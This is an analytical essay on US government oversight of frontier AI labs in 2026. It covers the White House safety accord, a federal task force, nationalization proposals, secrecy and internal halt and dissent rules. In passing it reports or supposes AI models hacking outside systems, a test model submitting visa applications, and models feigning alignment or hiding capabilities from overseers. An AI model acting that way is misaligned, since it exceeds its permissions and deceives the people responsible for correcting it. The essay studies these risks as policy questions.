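On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his now-preferred term for AI, with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems they identify.

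These terms cover much more safety work than the June order, including alignment, training, and biological and chemical risks. They are also the easiest to ignore, because the accord creates no legal duties. Trump described it as "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sees it as a formal adoption of self-regulation. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the directors' committee may be the most valuable of the four layers, because staff could take warnings there after executives had dismissed them.

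Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It has 120 days from that meeting, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.

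The Super Intelligence Force began by commissioning a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Members did not discuss new laws or rules, but the force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate reporting incidents late or fixing them inadequately. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

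Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the force's vice chairs, is to build the system through which labs report breaches and other failures. He had argued the Pentagon's side in its dispute with Anthropic. A lab may be slow to report an embarrassing failure to an official who also represents a large customer, especially if the lab and that customer are in court against each other.

On December 3, the force's leaders met the six companies and set deadlines. The companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, then set control standards and create their independent committees by January 31, 2027. The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that the parties had not yet fully defined the "key areas" the new controls should monitor.

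Four weeks is a short time to find a competent auditor who knows what to audit. Few organizations have done this work, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into one of them, METR. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors. A company that already works closely with outside evaluators could meet the deadline with little change, but one without a functioning safety team could comply in name only.

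### Testing the label of partial nationalization

Distinguishing three kinds of state influence helps in judging whether the labs are now partly nationalized. The state advises when a company can refuse with little consequence, sets conditions when refusing would mean losing a contract or a smooth release, and commands when it gives an order backed by law. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

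| Decision | The state's influence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is hired | Advises; conditions for classified work | The accord calls for internal safety teams, and staff on secret contracts need clearances |
| What is trained | Advises; conditions for models it buys | The accord covers monitoring during training but sets no limits on it |
| What is released | Conditions; has commanded once | OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the export controls on Anthropic |
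| What is published | Little influence on company-funded research; commands for classified work | Labs still publish papers and system cards, while the NSA's assessments are secret |
| How models are used | Conditions for government use | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms and the supply chain label |

The label fits the release of the strongest models reasonably well. In principle, a lab can still launch a model without permission, but two of the three leading developers have restricted a model because the government wanted them to, and each restored or widened access only after officials relented. Hiring, training and publication don't fit the label well. A safety researcher at one of these companies who does no classified work has the same employer as in 2024 and much the same freedom.

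Use is the hardest case. The Pentagon declined to buy Anthropic's product on Anthropic's terms, and it also tried to punish the company's refusal to change them by harming its dealings with others. Still, Anthropic kept its two limits, which a state in control of the decision would have removed.

### Ordinary procurement and regulation

A less dramatic reading is that the labs have acquired a large customer and a nervous regulator, as other companies with dangerous products did before them. Armies have always been demanding customers. Governments license drugs and certify aircraft, and no one says they have nationalized Pfizer or Boeing. They also restrict exports of many technologies with military uses. CAISI's tests and the accord are voluntary, and the export controls on Anthropic lasted 19 days. A White House spokeswoman, quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on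 frontier AI cybersecurity*, called the June order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

Critics reply that frontier labs lack the protections of ordinary regulation. An aircraft maker can read the certification rules, which rest on a statute, and can challenge a refusal in court, whereas a frontier lab faces a classified benchmark, an unpublished framework, and an order that disclaims the power officials seem to be exercising. Critics add that an ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms buys elsewhere, without trying to drive away the supplier's other customers. The Center for American Progress concedes that the government may have had legitimate grounds to restrict Mythos, and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the use of such power without rules.

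That complaint is persuasive, but it mostly shows that the regulation is irregular. A government can control a little or a lot of what a company does, whether it acts arbitrarily or under clear and lawful rules.

Three bills now before Congress would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, which would in effect make the administration's current practice law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act prescribes the least of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

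The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they are used, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, so it could forbid fully automated AI research. Most of these powers would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

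Such a law would answer much of the objection to secret and improvised control. It would also make the state's advice on training binding, which would bring the labs closer to partial nationalization than anything the administration has done since 2024.

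## The case that government control would make AI development safer

Advocates of a government AI project tend to think that regulating competing companies, as the bills before Congress would, is too slow or too weak for the AI they expect. The best-known version of their case is *The Project*, a chapter from a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He calls this more a forecast than a recommendation, though he also thinks no other arrangement is sane. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing.

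Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how such a project could work. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they share most of Aschenbrenner's premises but worry more about execution. Superintelligence here means AI significantly more capable than humans at every task.

### Competition between labs

A lab that spends six months making a model safer can lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. Aschenbrenner doubts that labs would keep their promises in a close race, and expects at least some labs to neglect safety even if most did not. Harris and Harris add that the market pays for only some safety work. A company gains from stopping its chatbot from embarrassing it, but gains little from research on controlling systems far smarter than any it sells today. Many of the lab employees they interviewed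 did not expect their leaders to act on signs that a model was deceptive.

The evidence for this premise has become stronger since 2025. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Companies have an interest in blaming competition for their own choices, but these executives are still admitting that a lab's good intentions are not enough, as Aschenbrenner argued.

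Competition also has safety benefits that a merger would remove. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh both sides and note that rivals have reasons to look for flaws in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. But customers can't easily tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. The Future of Life Institute's grades also suggest that competitive pressure influences some companies but hardly affects others, since xAI still gets a failing grade despite Anthropic's example.

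Regulation could also slow the race between American labs. Aschenbrenner accepts that this might work if AI developed slowly, but he expects a year in which AI automates AI research and the situation changes every week. Officials might face ambiguous alignment tests, a proposal to delay the next training run by three months, and an intelligence report that China has stolen the current model. He thinks such decisions need something closer to a wartime command than a standards body. The emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act would meet part of this objection if someone in government knew enough to issue one in time.

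### One rule for stopping

A single project could also pause longer without losing its lead. Suppose the best American lab is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and twelve months ahead of the best Chinese lab. Acting alone, it can pause for two months before it loses first place, but a project that had absorbed the American rival could pause for almost twelve. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead. Pooling the labs' chips might lengthen the lead further, so a faster American program could have more time for safety work.

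Harris and Harris say the project should be able to stop if there is evidence of a serious security breach, technical evidence that a system would be too hard to control, or signs that oversight is failing. Major training decisions would need approval from separate leaders for strategy, security and control. A full-time expert on control would report directly to the head of the project and have some authority over development and deployment. The project would also reserve computing power for control research and protect researchers who disagreed with their managers.

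The government would also have to stop anyone from racing outside the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president could use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to the project that nobody else had enough for a frontier training run. A court that read the act as narrowly as Mark and Scher do might not allow this use.

Merging American labs would not stop Chinese ones. Harris and Harris concede that a project would use too much energy to hide, and that China would respond by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the American effort. They reply that China is already racing, and cite a Chinese investment in AI worth about $275 billion in local purchasing power. Hadshar and Davidson think the race would probably intensify anyway. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranks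 a national project above private companies for safety but below them for avoiding hostile competition and violent conflict. Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies, but rates it the least feasible of the three.

A project founded to beat China might also be unable to use its lead to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that the argument for creating the project would make slowing down politically harder at the crucial moment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a country whose main aim is to reach AGI first has a reason to avoid any rule that slows its own developers. That would include a rule giving someone the power to halt the project.

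Harris and Harris would try to get the lead mainly by delaying Chinese projects and securing American labs before pushing research forward. With better intelligence about China, the United States might even be able to choose not to build a superintelligence it could not control. This is a coherent answer, but delaying Chinese projects would involve offensive operations, which they admit risk escalation. The plan also requires the project's leaders to believe reports that China is far behind, when their budget may depend on China being close.

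Many people who want the state to be able to stop AI development have not asked it to own the labs. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 lab employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The labs could also agree among themselves, but they worry that cooperating with competitors would attract antitrust regulators. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that governments create legal ways for labs to cooperate. Any of these approaches could give the country a common stopping rule while leaving several companies in place. A supporter of a single government project can fairly reply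 that its director would only have to tell the staff to stop, whereas a regulator would have to check that each company had stopped.

### Protection from theft

Theft of a model can make a lab's caution irrelevant. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the lab's safeguards. Aschenbrenner thinks this danger alone makes a government project necessary.

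According to Harris and Harris, the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. A former OpenAI researcher told them that two security flaws together made it possible to extract some of the company's most valuable secrets, and that the flaws went unaddressed for months. Spies may not need the model weights. Lab researchers believed that one training idea, which an expert could explain to another in ten minutes, might let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed AI Futures Project founder Daniel Kokotajlo, says he has heard similar things from the labs' own security staff.

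Much of this testimony is anonymous, and "almost certainly" is a judgment based largely on interviews rather than a documented theft at every lab. But security was clearly poor at the time. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. The third level should stop criminal gangs, and the fifth is meant to stop the most capable foreign governments.

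The state has tools that companies lack. It knows how foreign spies operate and can legally counterattack. It can also vet and monitor staff far more intrusively, and it holds the classified standards for preventing computers from leaking information through electromagnetic signals.

The government could offer much of this help to several companies at once. Hadshar and Davidson, who say they are not experts, see no reason in principle why the government could not provide or require strong security. Harris and Harris themselves want the National Security Agency to work directly with every frontier lab. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, notes that much of the supply chain for submarines and bombers is private and open, although the military keeps the designs secret. A merged project might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks.

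Security slows research, so no lab will volunteer to tighten it first. A rule that applied to every lab would solve that part of the problem. Buildings are harder to fix. Harris and Harris reported that several teams studying whether existing data centers could be upgraded to withstand a hostile state had tentatively concluded that they could not. If they are right, somebody has to build new ones, and one secure site should be easier to build and defend than four. But the companies could share such a site without merging.

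### Elected officials instead of company boards

Aschenbrenner compares a private lab with superintelligence to a private company with nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone would want Elon Musk to command the nuclear arsenal. He argues that American courts, elections and military officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the government, whereas the special governance of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested it. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.

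The labs partly agree. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that decisions about frontier risks belong to representative government rather than to "private companies acting alone". Altman has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. From the left, Ackerman (2026) treats the matter as a question of sovereignty in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* and would seize the companies without paying their owners. He objects that Anthropic's draft bill would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He calls this permission to kill 50 people, which is harsh, but he has a point that a company should not choose the number.

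Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, make a democratic argument very different from Aschenbrenner's. They want the government to turn the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them, rather than let them collapse. Congress would oversee the research, and regulated utilities would run the data centers, much as they supply water or electricity. The models would be open and transparent, and the aim would be useful AI rather than AGI. The plan would therefore reduce the danger by leaving the race to AGI, which Aschenbrenner wants to win. Neither company has failed, so the plan's condition has not yet been met.

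Two months earlier, Nathan Sanders and Schneier had been wary of a milder form of public ownership, Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal that the government take half the stock of the leading AI companies. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argued that a government that profits from AI companies has a reason to relax the rules on them. They preferred publicly built models that would compete with private ones. A national laboratory without shareholders would avoid this conflict of interest, though it could acquire others.

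An advocate of nationalization can't easily argue that it would bring both tighter security and more openness, because a site locked down against Chinese spies can't also let the public inspect its most advanced models.

Hadshar and Davidson judge a single project "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover, for example, that someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to that person. A project's leaders could also abandon its internal checks more easily than they could get rid of a competitor. Harris and Harris also warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions independently, as in nuclear command.

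Aschenbrenner replies that the American military could already seize power, and that the country's institutions, rather than private armies, prevent it from doing so. He would also have the Senate confirm the project's key officials. His reply is less reassuring because the government is already reviewing AI models under an unpublished framework.

### Experience with dangerous technology

Harris and Harris say the Energy Department would probably have to oversee a national project because it has expertise in security, nonproliferation, energy and supercomputers. Schneier and Sanders cite the achievements of public research in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. Supporters can also point to the nuclear navy's long record of running reactors.

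These writers want the government involved but have little faith in it. Aschenbrenner recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his early nuclear research, and that in 1941 an American committee at first ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. He is confident that startups would handle AI's dangers worse than a government project would, but not that a government project would handle them competently.

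Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted, some of them in government, doubted that the state could run a project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore give the state a narrower role. It would supervise the project, closely monitor security, control and the chain of command, and pay for the safety work that investors won't fund. The labs would build the models, and their investors would share in the profits. This plan is easier to defend than a full takeover, and it is fairly close to a law that puts government evaluators inside the labs. The main difference is that the labs would stop competing with one another.

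### The facts the case depends on

The case for a single government project needs most of the following claims to be true.

- Regulation cannot do enough to restrain racing between American labs. Hadshar and Davidson think it probably can, but admit that good rules are hard to write for such a young field.
- China would speed up less than the United States if the American labs merged. A shortage of advanced chips in China would make this more likely.
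- The leaders of a project created to win a race would stop when their own experts told them to. Earlier state projects are the best available evidence on this.
- The government can protect one project from foreign spies but not several.
- Checks on the project would survive once it had become very powerful. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a convincing design.
- Losing control of AI is a greater danger than a small group using it to seize power. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Harris and Harris asked 12 current and former lab researchers how likely humans were to lose control of a superintelligence once someone built it, and typical answers ranged from 10 to 80 percent. Someone near the top of that range could share Hadshar and Davidson's fears about concentrated power and still favor a single project, if it made losing control even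 modestly less likely.

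## The case that secrecy and state command would weaken safety

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, fears losing control of AI more than any other danger it poses. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that a secret project would make that loss more likely.

Kokotajlo describes a private company, rather than a nationalized project, that builds AGI, hides it from the public and tells a few people in the White House. His reasoning applies at least as well to a classified government project, where an employee who talked could go to prison. But it also counts against any private lab that behaves the same way.

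### How a small group could fool itself

In 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically existed inside a lab for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected the gap to grow, because leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and an order to stop. AI that automated research would also let them work with fewer people. Only a few dozen staff would check whether the newest models were trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports.

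The evidence in those reports would often be ambiguous. Suppose a model behaves well in every test, but one researcher suspects it is pretending. Redesigning the model might let staff monitor its thinking, but would take a lot of time and money, produce a weaker model, and perhaps not work. Kokotajlo expects the people in charge to decide the model is probably fine, because they would want to believe that they had not taken huge risks and that the methods they had approved were sound. Outside experts could challenge them, but the White House would invite few, since each one might leak information.

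A worried employee would also have nobody to turn to for help. Kokotajlo thinks a company's leaders would tell the president early, partly to protect themselves. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supported it would think "Traitor!" The White House could then help discredit the warning, and probably nobody else in government could stop the project without the president's approval.

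If Kokotajlo's account is right, such a project would probably select its staff for loyalty and optimism, though he does not quite say this. Security officers look for potential leakers, managers lose patience with people who keep asking for delays, and those who find the project reckless are the most likely to quit. The remaining staff could be honest and still give their leaders more optimistic reports than a broader group of experts would. Nobody has measured this effect in an AI lab, though the departure of the Superalignment team's leaders from OpenAI fits the pattern.

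Misplaced optimism is especially dangerous with AI. Developers can usually repair an ordinary fault once they notice it, but a model with the wrong goals might try to stop them from noticing. A single failure of this kind could be catastrophic if the model were more capable than its developers and had wide access to their systems. Kokotajlo compares this with rocketry. SpaceX still loses rockets despite well-understood physics and decades of measurements, but it can then correct its simulations and try again. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire.

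He concludes that the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that its overseers think is aligned. In a footnote, he gives rough probabilities for several types of misalignment. The numbering does not match his list, but he seems to leave only about 15 percent for a fully aligned system. He calls such numbers very difficult to estimate and says he is not confident in the argument as a whole.

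Some private labs have since become more open than he expected. METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, for example, and several labs have disclosed embarrassing incidents. The government has acted more as he predicted, with classified tests and an unpublished framework.

### The openness Kokotajlo wants

Kokotajlo used to think openness would intensify the race to AGI, but he changed his mind when he concluded that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He now wants the public to know what the best models can do and scientists to be able to study them, while the weights stay secret. Under his proposal, a company would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was using internally, publish its safety case, and let employees criticize the safety case without asking permission. He estimates this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower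 into checking the company's reasoning.

By August 2026, he had gone further, describing on a Lawfare podcast a plan he wrote with colleagues for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. *AI 2040* would require all new AI research and training to take place in data centers that published their activity and admitted inspectors from several countries. He prefers this to relying on a regulator, which he calls "just a few people" who may lack expertise or come under the industry's influence. If everyone could see the research, the public could also see whether officials were punishing one company for something they let another do.

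### When the buyer is also the judge

A government agency may want to use the capability whose danger it has to assess. The NSA helps decide which models have dangerous hacking capabilities, but as an intelligence agency it also has its own uses for those capabilities. An NSA official who judged a model too unreliable to use would be taking a tool away from colleagues. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects to giving this role to an agency of the Defense Department and asks who will learn the results of its evaluations.

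The problem is older than AI. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes the economist Alfred Kahn on a related problem. Kahn found that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with that of existing companies.

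When the government held models back in June 2026, the restrictions mainly affected users outside the government, so they contradict this argument less than they seem to. According to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, the NSA kept its contract with Anthropic. An agency could easily restrict what the public may use while being lenient about its own use, and classification would hide the lenient decisions.

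Private labs have a similar conflict of interest, because they judge the safety of models they hope to sell. A military also has good reason to reject a system that might disobey orders. The argument against letting a government judge the safety of its own models is therefore strongest where secrecy keeps anyone else from checking its work.

### Ball's warning about classified testing

Dean Ball was the main staff author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. On a June 2026 podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he warned that Executive Order 14409 could lead to "government monopolization of frontier AI", with intelligence agencies testing models the public did not know existed, against standards nobody could disclose. He said he would object whoever was president.

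Ball's argument concerns both civil liberties and the quality of decisions. He thinks of society as an information-processing system in which millions of people work on a new problem in parallel. The administration had instead left AI policy to about 20 people, 15 of whom, by his estimate, knew little about the subject. He praised the NSA's skill in cybersecurity and did not blame busy officials for improvising, but he thought a small closed group would make brittle decisions.

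In *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball adds that developers learn how to make models safe partly by watching people use them. Anthropic had released Fable with very tight safeguards. He thinks the company would have learned from large-scale use how to loosen some of them without making the model more dangerous, but the government's intervention cut that process short. His point applies better to misuse than to deceptive models, which might behave well for millions of users while waiting for a better opportunity.

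When Ball published the essay on June 26, he was due to start work at OpenAI in ten days, leading a new team on frontier AI policy, as Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* announced. That same day, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Ball wrote that his views were not OpenAI's, and he had criticized the order when Trump signed it. Still, OpenAI shares his complaint that every week of delay cuts into the short period in which a lab recovers a model's cost. In July, a senior administration official and an adviser attacked his views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), which suggested that the dispute could complicate OpenAI's relations with the government.

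"Monopolization" describes a possible future better than the present. The labs know their own models, publish system cards and can show unreleased models to METR. The government would have something like a monopoly on knowledge about the models only if it classified the labs' own results or took over the labs.

Ball would have private auditors inspect the labs, perhaps under government license, because they could pay specialists more than an agency can and buy computing power faster. He concedes that wanting the government to do the job is "not a crazy view", and he admits that his auditors would at first check only whether labs followed their own safety frameworks. He and Kokotajlo have written transparency proposals together, although Kokotajlo wants to delay superintelligence and Ball worries about delays to releases.

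### Concentrated power and political control

Kokotajlo and Ball both worry about who would control a project as well as who could inspect it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought fear that a single project would concentrate too much power. They expect AGI projects to work closely with the government however many there are, but they think fewer projects would mean closer ties and less independence on both sides, because the president has limited time to divide among them. Such close ties might make it harder for officials to restrain a project.

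A well-designed project could reduce the danger by publishing its risk analyses and letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson warn that its leaders could later abandon these measures. But they also concede that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies and might improve security, and they call the overall balance "very unclear".

Thierer opposes state control for reasons that have little to do with technical safety. He thinks people find out which ideas work through competition, and that a government that owned part of the industry would protect favored companies, discourage new ones and pressure companies over their models' outputs. He points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open.

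The steel example shows that even a limited stake can let politicians overrule a company's managers. They could use that power to make a lab more careful, as supporters of state control hope, or to make it finish a model before an election. Kahn's work is weaker support for Thierer's argument because Kahn's best-known target, the Civil Aeronautics Board, regulated private airlines and did not own them. The lesson is therefore as much about regulation as about ownership. However, Thierer prefers general rules to a special agency for AI, and general rules may be harder for one industry to capture.

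### Private labs are secretive too

Supporters of state control can reply that these critics compare a secret government with an open industry that does not exist. According to Nardo's *Model access for third parties* (2026), the labs' most powerful models were unavailable in late June 2026 to the public at any price and to almost all outside safety researchers. In a comment on Nardo's post, someone from the evaluator Apollo Research said that Apollo could not use Fable without Anthropic's restrictions on AI research. However, METR got unrestricted access to GPT-5.6 before its release.

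Delays in outsiders' access to new models will matter more if AI speeds up research. Nardo uses a forecast in which, by February 2029, the best internal models make software research 84 times faster. Outsiders using models six months older would work only 3.3 times faster. Nardo thinks these figures overstate the gap because not all safety work is software research. Still, outsiders could fall far behind even without classification.

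The reply refutes the assumption that private ownership guarantees openness, but it does less to show that a takeover would be harmless. A company can decide to admit an evaluator next week, and its employees can quit and describe most of what worried them. Under classification, admitting the evaluator and describing those worries would both require official permission. Nardo also expects the government to pressure labs to release less.

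### The cost of publishing

Openness helps competitors as well as critics. One reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected online that test scores and model access would show other developers which research to pursue and help them raise money for it. Those developers could also train their own models on the answers from the leader's model. Another reader suggested that the most careful companies might most need secrecy.

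Kokotajlo replies that China will learn the important secrets by spying, as the Soviet Union did during the Manhattan Project, so secrecy mainly keeps Congress and the public ignorant. He adds that a safety case would do little to help anyone build a model faster. Harris and Harris agree about Chinese spying but conclude instead that the government should secure the labs. The spying argument also doesn't cover every rival, because American companies and smaller countries probably can't steal as much as China can.

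Kokotajlo's own side accepts that full openness would have serious drawbacks. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* admits that publishing all research would end any chance of protecting new training methods from the most capable spies. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee writes that it would destroy valuable company property and lose the United States much of its lead over China. The employee expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Kokotajlo's original proposal, to keep the weights secret and monitor outside researchers, would have smaller drawbacks and still let far more people look for misalignment.

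### Outside experts rarely stop anything

A skeptic could also question how much outside experts have achieved. No independent evaluator has the power to stop a release at a leading American lab. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence in several reviews but accepted the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low. A METR researcher commented under Nardo's post that the organization is "not very adversarial with labs on an everyday level". Officials, by contrast, got two labs to restrict their best models within a month.

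Kokotajlo largely accepts this. He writes that even under his proposals, the same small and biased group would make the decisions, though they would hear from a much wider range of people. Outside review has already improved the evidence. Anthropic found a missed hacking incident while preparing records for METR. A government that could stop a project would still need someone to tell it when to do so, and officials who hear only from the project's own staff may never learn that they should stop it.

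### What would have to be true

The case against state control depends on the government being more secretive than the labs would have been. The government's record since June supports this. But a public agency could publish more than a frightened company does, and a company close to superintelligence might stop publishing without a government order.

Kokotajlo's argument also depends on outsiders finding dangers that insiders miss. It is strongest if the signs of misalignment are subtle but someone with a new method or less to lose might recognize them. Another 10,000 researchers would not help if a few dozen competent people could already spot the signs, or if nobody could detect them.

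Much also depends on whether the government could keep its secrets from China. If it could not, classification would mostly hide the work from Americans who might correct it. But if secrecy would hold, publishing the same work might lose the country the lead it would need to slow down safely.

Finally, the people with the most serious doubts would have to leave, lose their access or keep quiet. A project that protected them and let them appeal to someone independent could avoid much of the self-deception Kokotajlo describes, even if it kept its research secret.

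## The case that the project's internal rules matter more than its owner

Most of the protections that might stop people in a secret project from fooling themselves are internal rules about who must report what, who may stop the work and who hears an appeal. Either a company or a government could adopt such rules. On the third view of state control, they matter more than who owns the project. Private labs still lack some of them, such as a safety team with the power to halt a project, and a government could easily take over a lab without adding any.

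Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse sets out a detailed version of these rules in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She assumes that the US government has merged AGI development into one project under its control, and asks how to make that project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the merger is likely or wise. Her seven "safety features" draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't name the experts or say how many she interviewed, so the design is better treated as one researcher's informed proposal than as a survey of the field. Four of the seven cover how the project reports danger, halts work, approves models and measures risk.

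### Getting bad news to the top

Technical staff would report on their models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever "effective compute" grew by a set amount or a model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance. Effective compute adjusts the amount of computation for improvements in algorithms, so it tracks a model's abilities better than computation alone. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. The capability trigger is meant to catch surprises between scheduled reports. It should be set well below the level that would force a halt, so that leaders hear of a danger while they still have time to think.

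For news that cannot wait, she borrows from CRITIC, which has carried urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials since 1959. According to a declassified CIA report, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. In the version described in a 1979 document, any government official could write a message, and the National Security Agency sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. An AI project would have to let contractors write messages too. CRITIC is a good model for speed but offers little help when recipients disagree about what a finding means.

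She wants a dissent channel for those disagreements, a formal route for staff to challenge a decision. *Stifling Dissent*, a study by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), distinguishes channels that only report disagreement from those that must resolve it. The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971, makes sure leaders hear an objection but obliges them to do little about it, and one former diplomat compared it to a shredder.

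Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Differing Professional Opinions process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which dates from 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. Under the NRC's rules (2023), an employee or contractor files a written objection to an established agency position, and a panel, normally of three people, investigates it. One member should come from a list the dissenter supplies, and the chair cannot be the dissenter's direct supervisor. The panel and the dissenter first agree on a summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to substitute an easier question. A dissenter who fears reprisals can work through a surrogate, usually a manager, who relays messages both ways.

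A senior official then decides and does not have to follow the panel's findings. Employees can appeal but contractors cannot, so an AI project that copied this rule would deny an appeal to any lab researchers it employed through a contractor.

The process sometimes works. In 2019, the NRC clarified its policies because of an employee's dissent about reactor fuel, which it had at first rejected. But according to POGO, staff used the process only about three times a year between 2010 and 2018, and every dissenter who answered a 2016 survey reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. That survey was small and measured only the dissenters' perceptions. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains a broader study of reprisals. The share of all staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015,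 with no significant change after 2009. The NRC is a civilian regulator that publishes many of its dissents. A classified project racing against China would probably find it harder to reassure its staff.

### Stopping a training run

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, even a junior member of the technical staff could halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. They would need only one other person, a designated contact, to carry out the instruction. The contact would avoid interacting with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk its overseers out of a halt. Keeping the run stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people as the hours passed.

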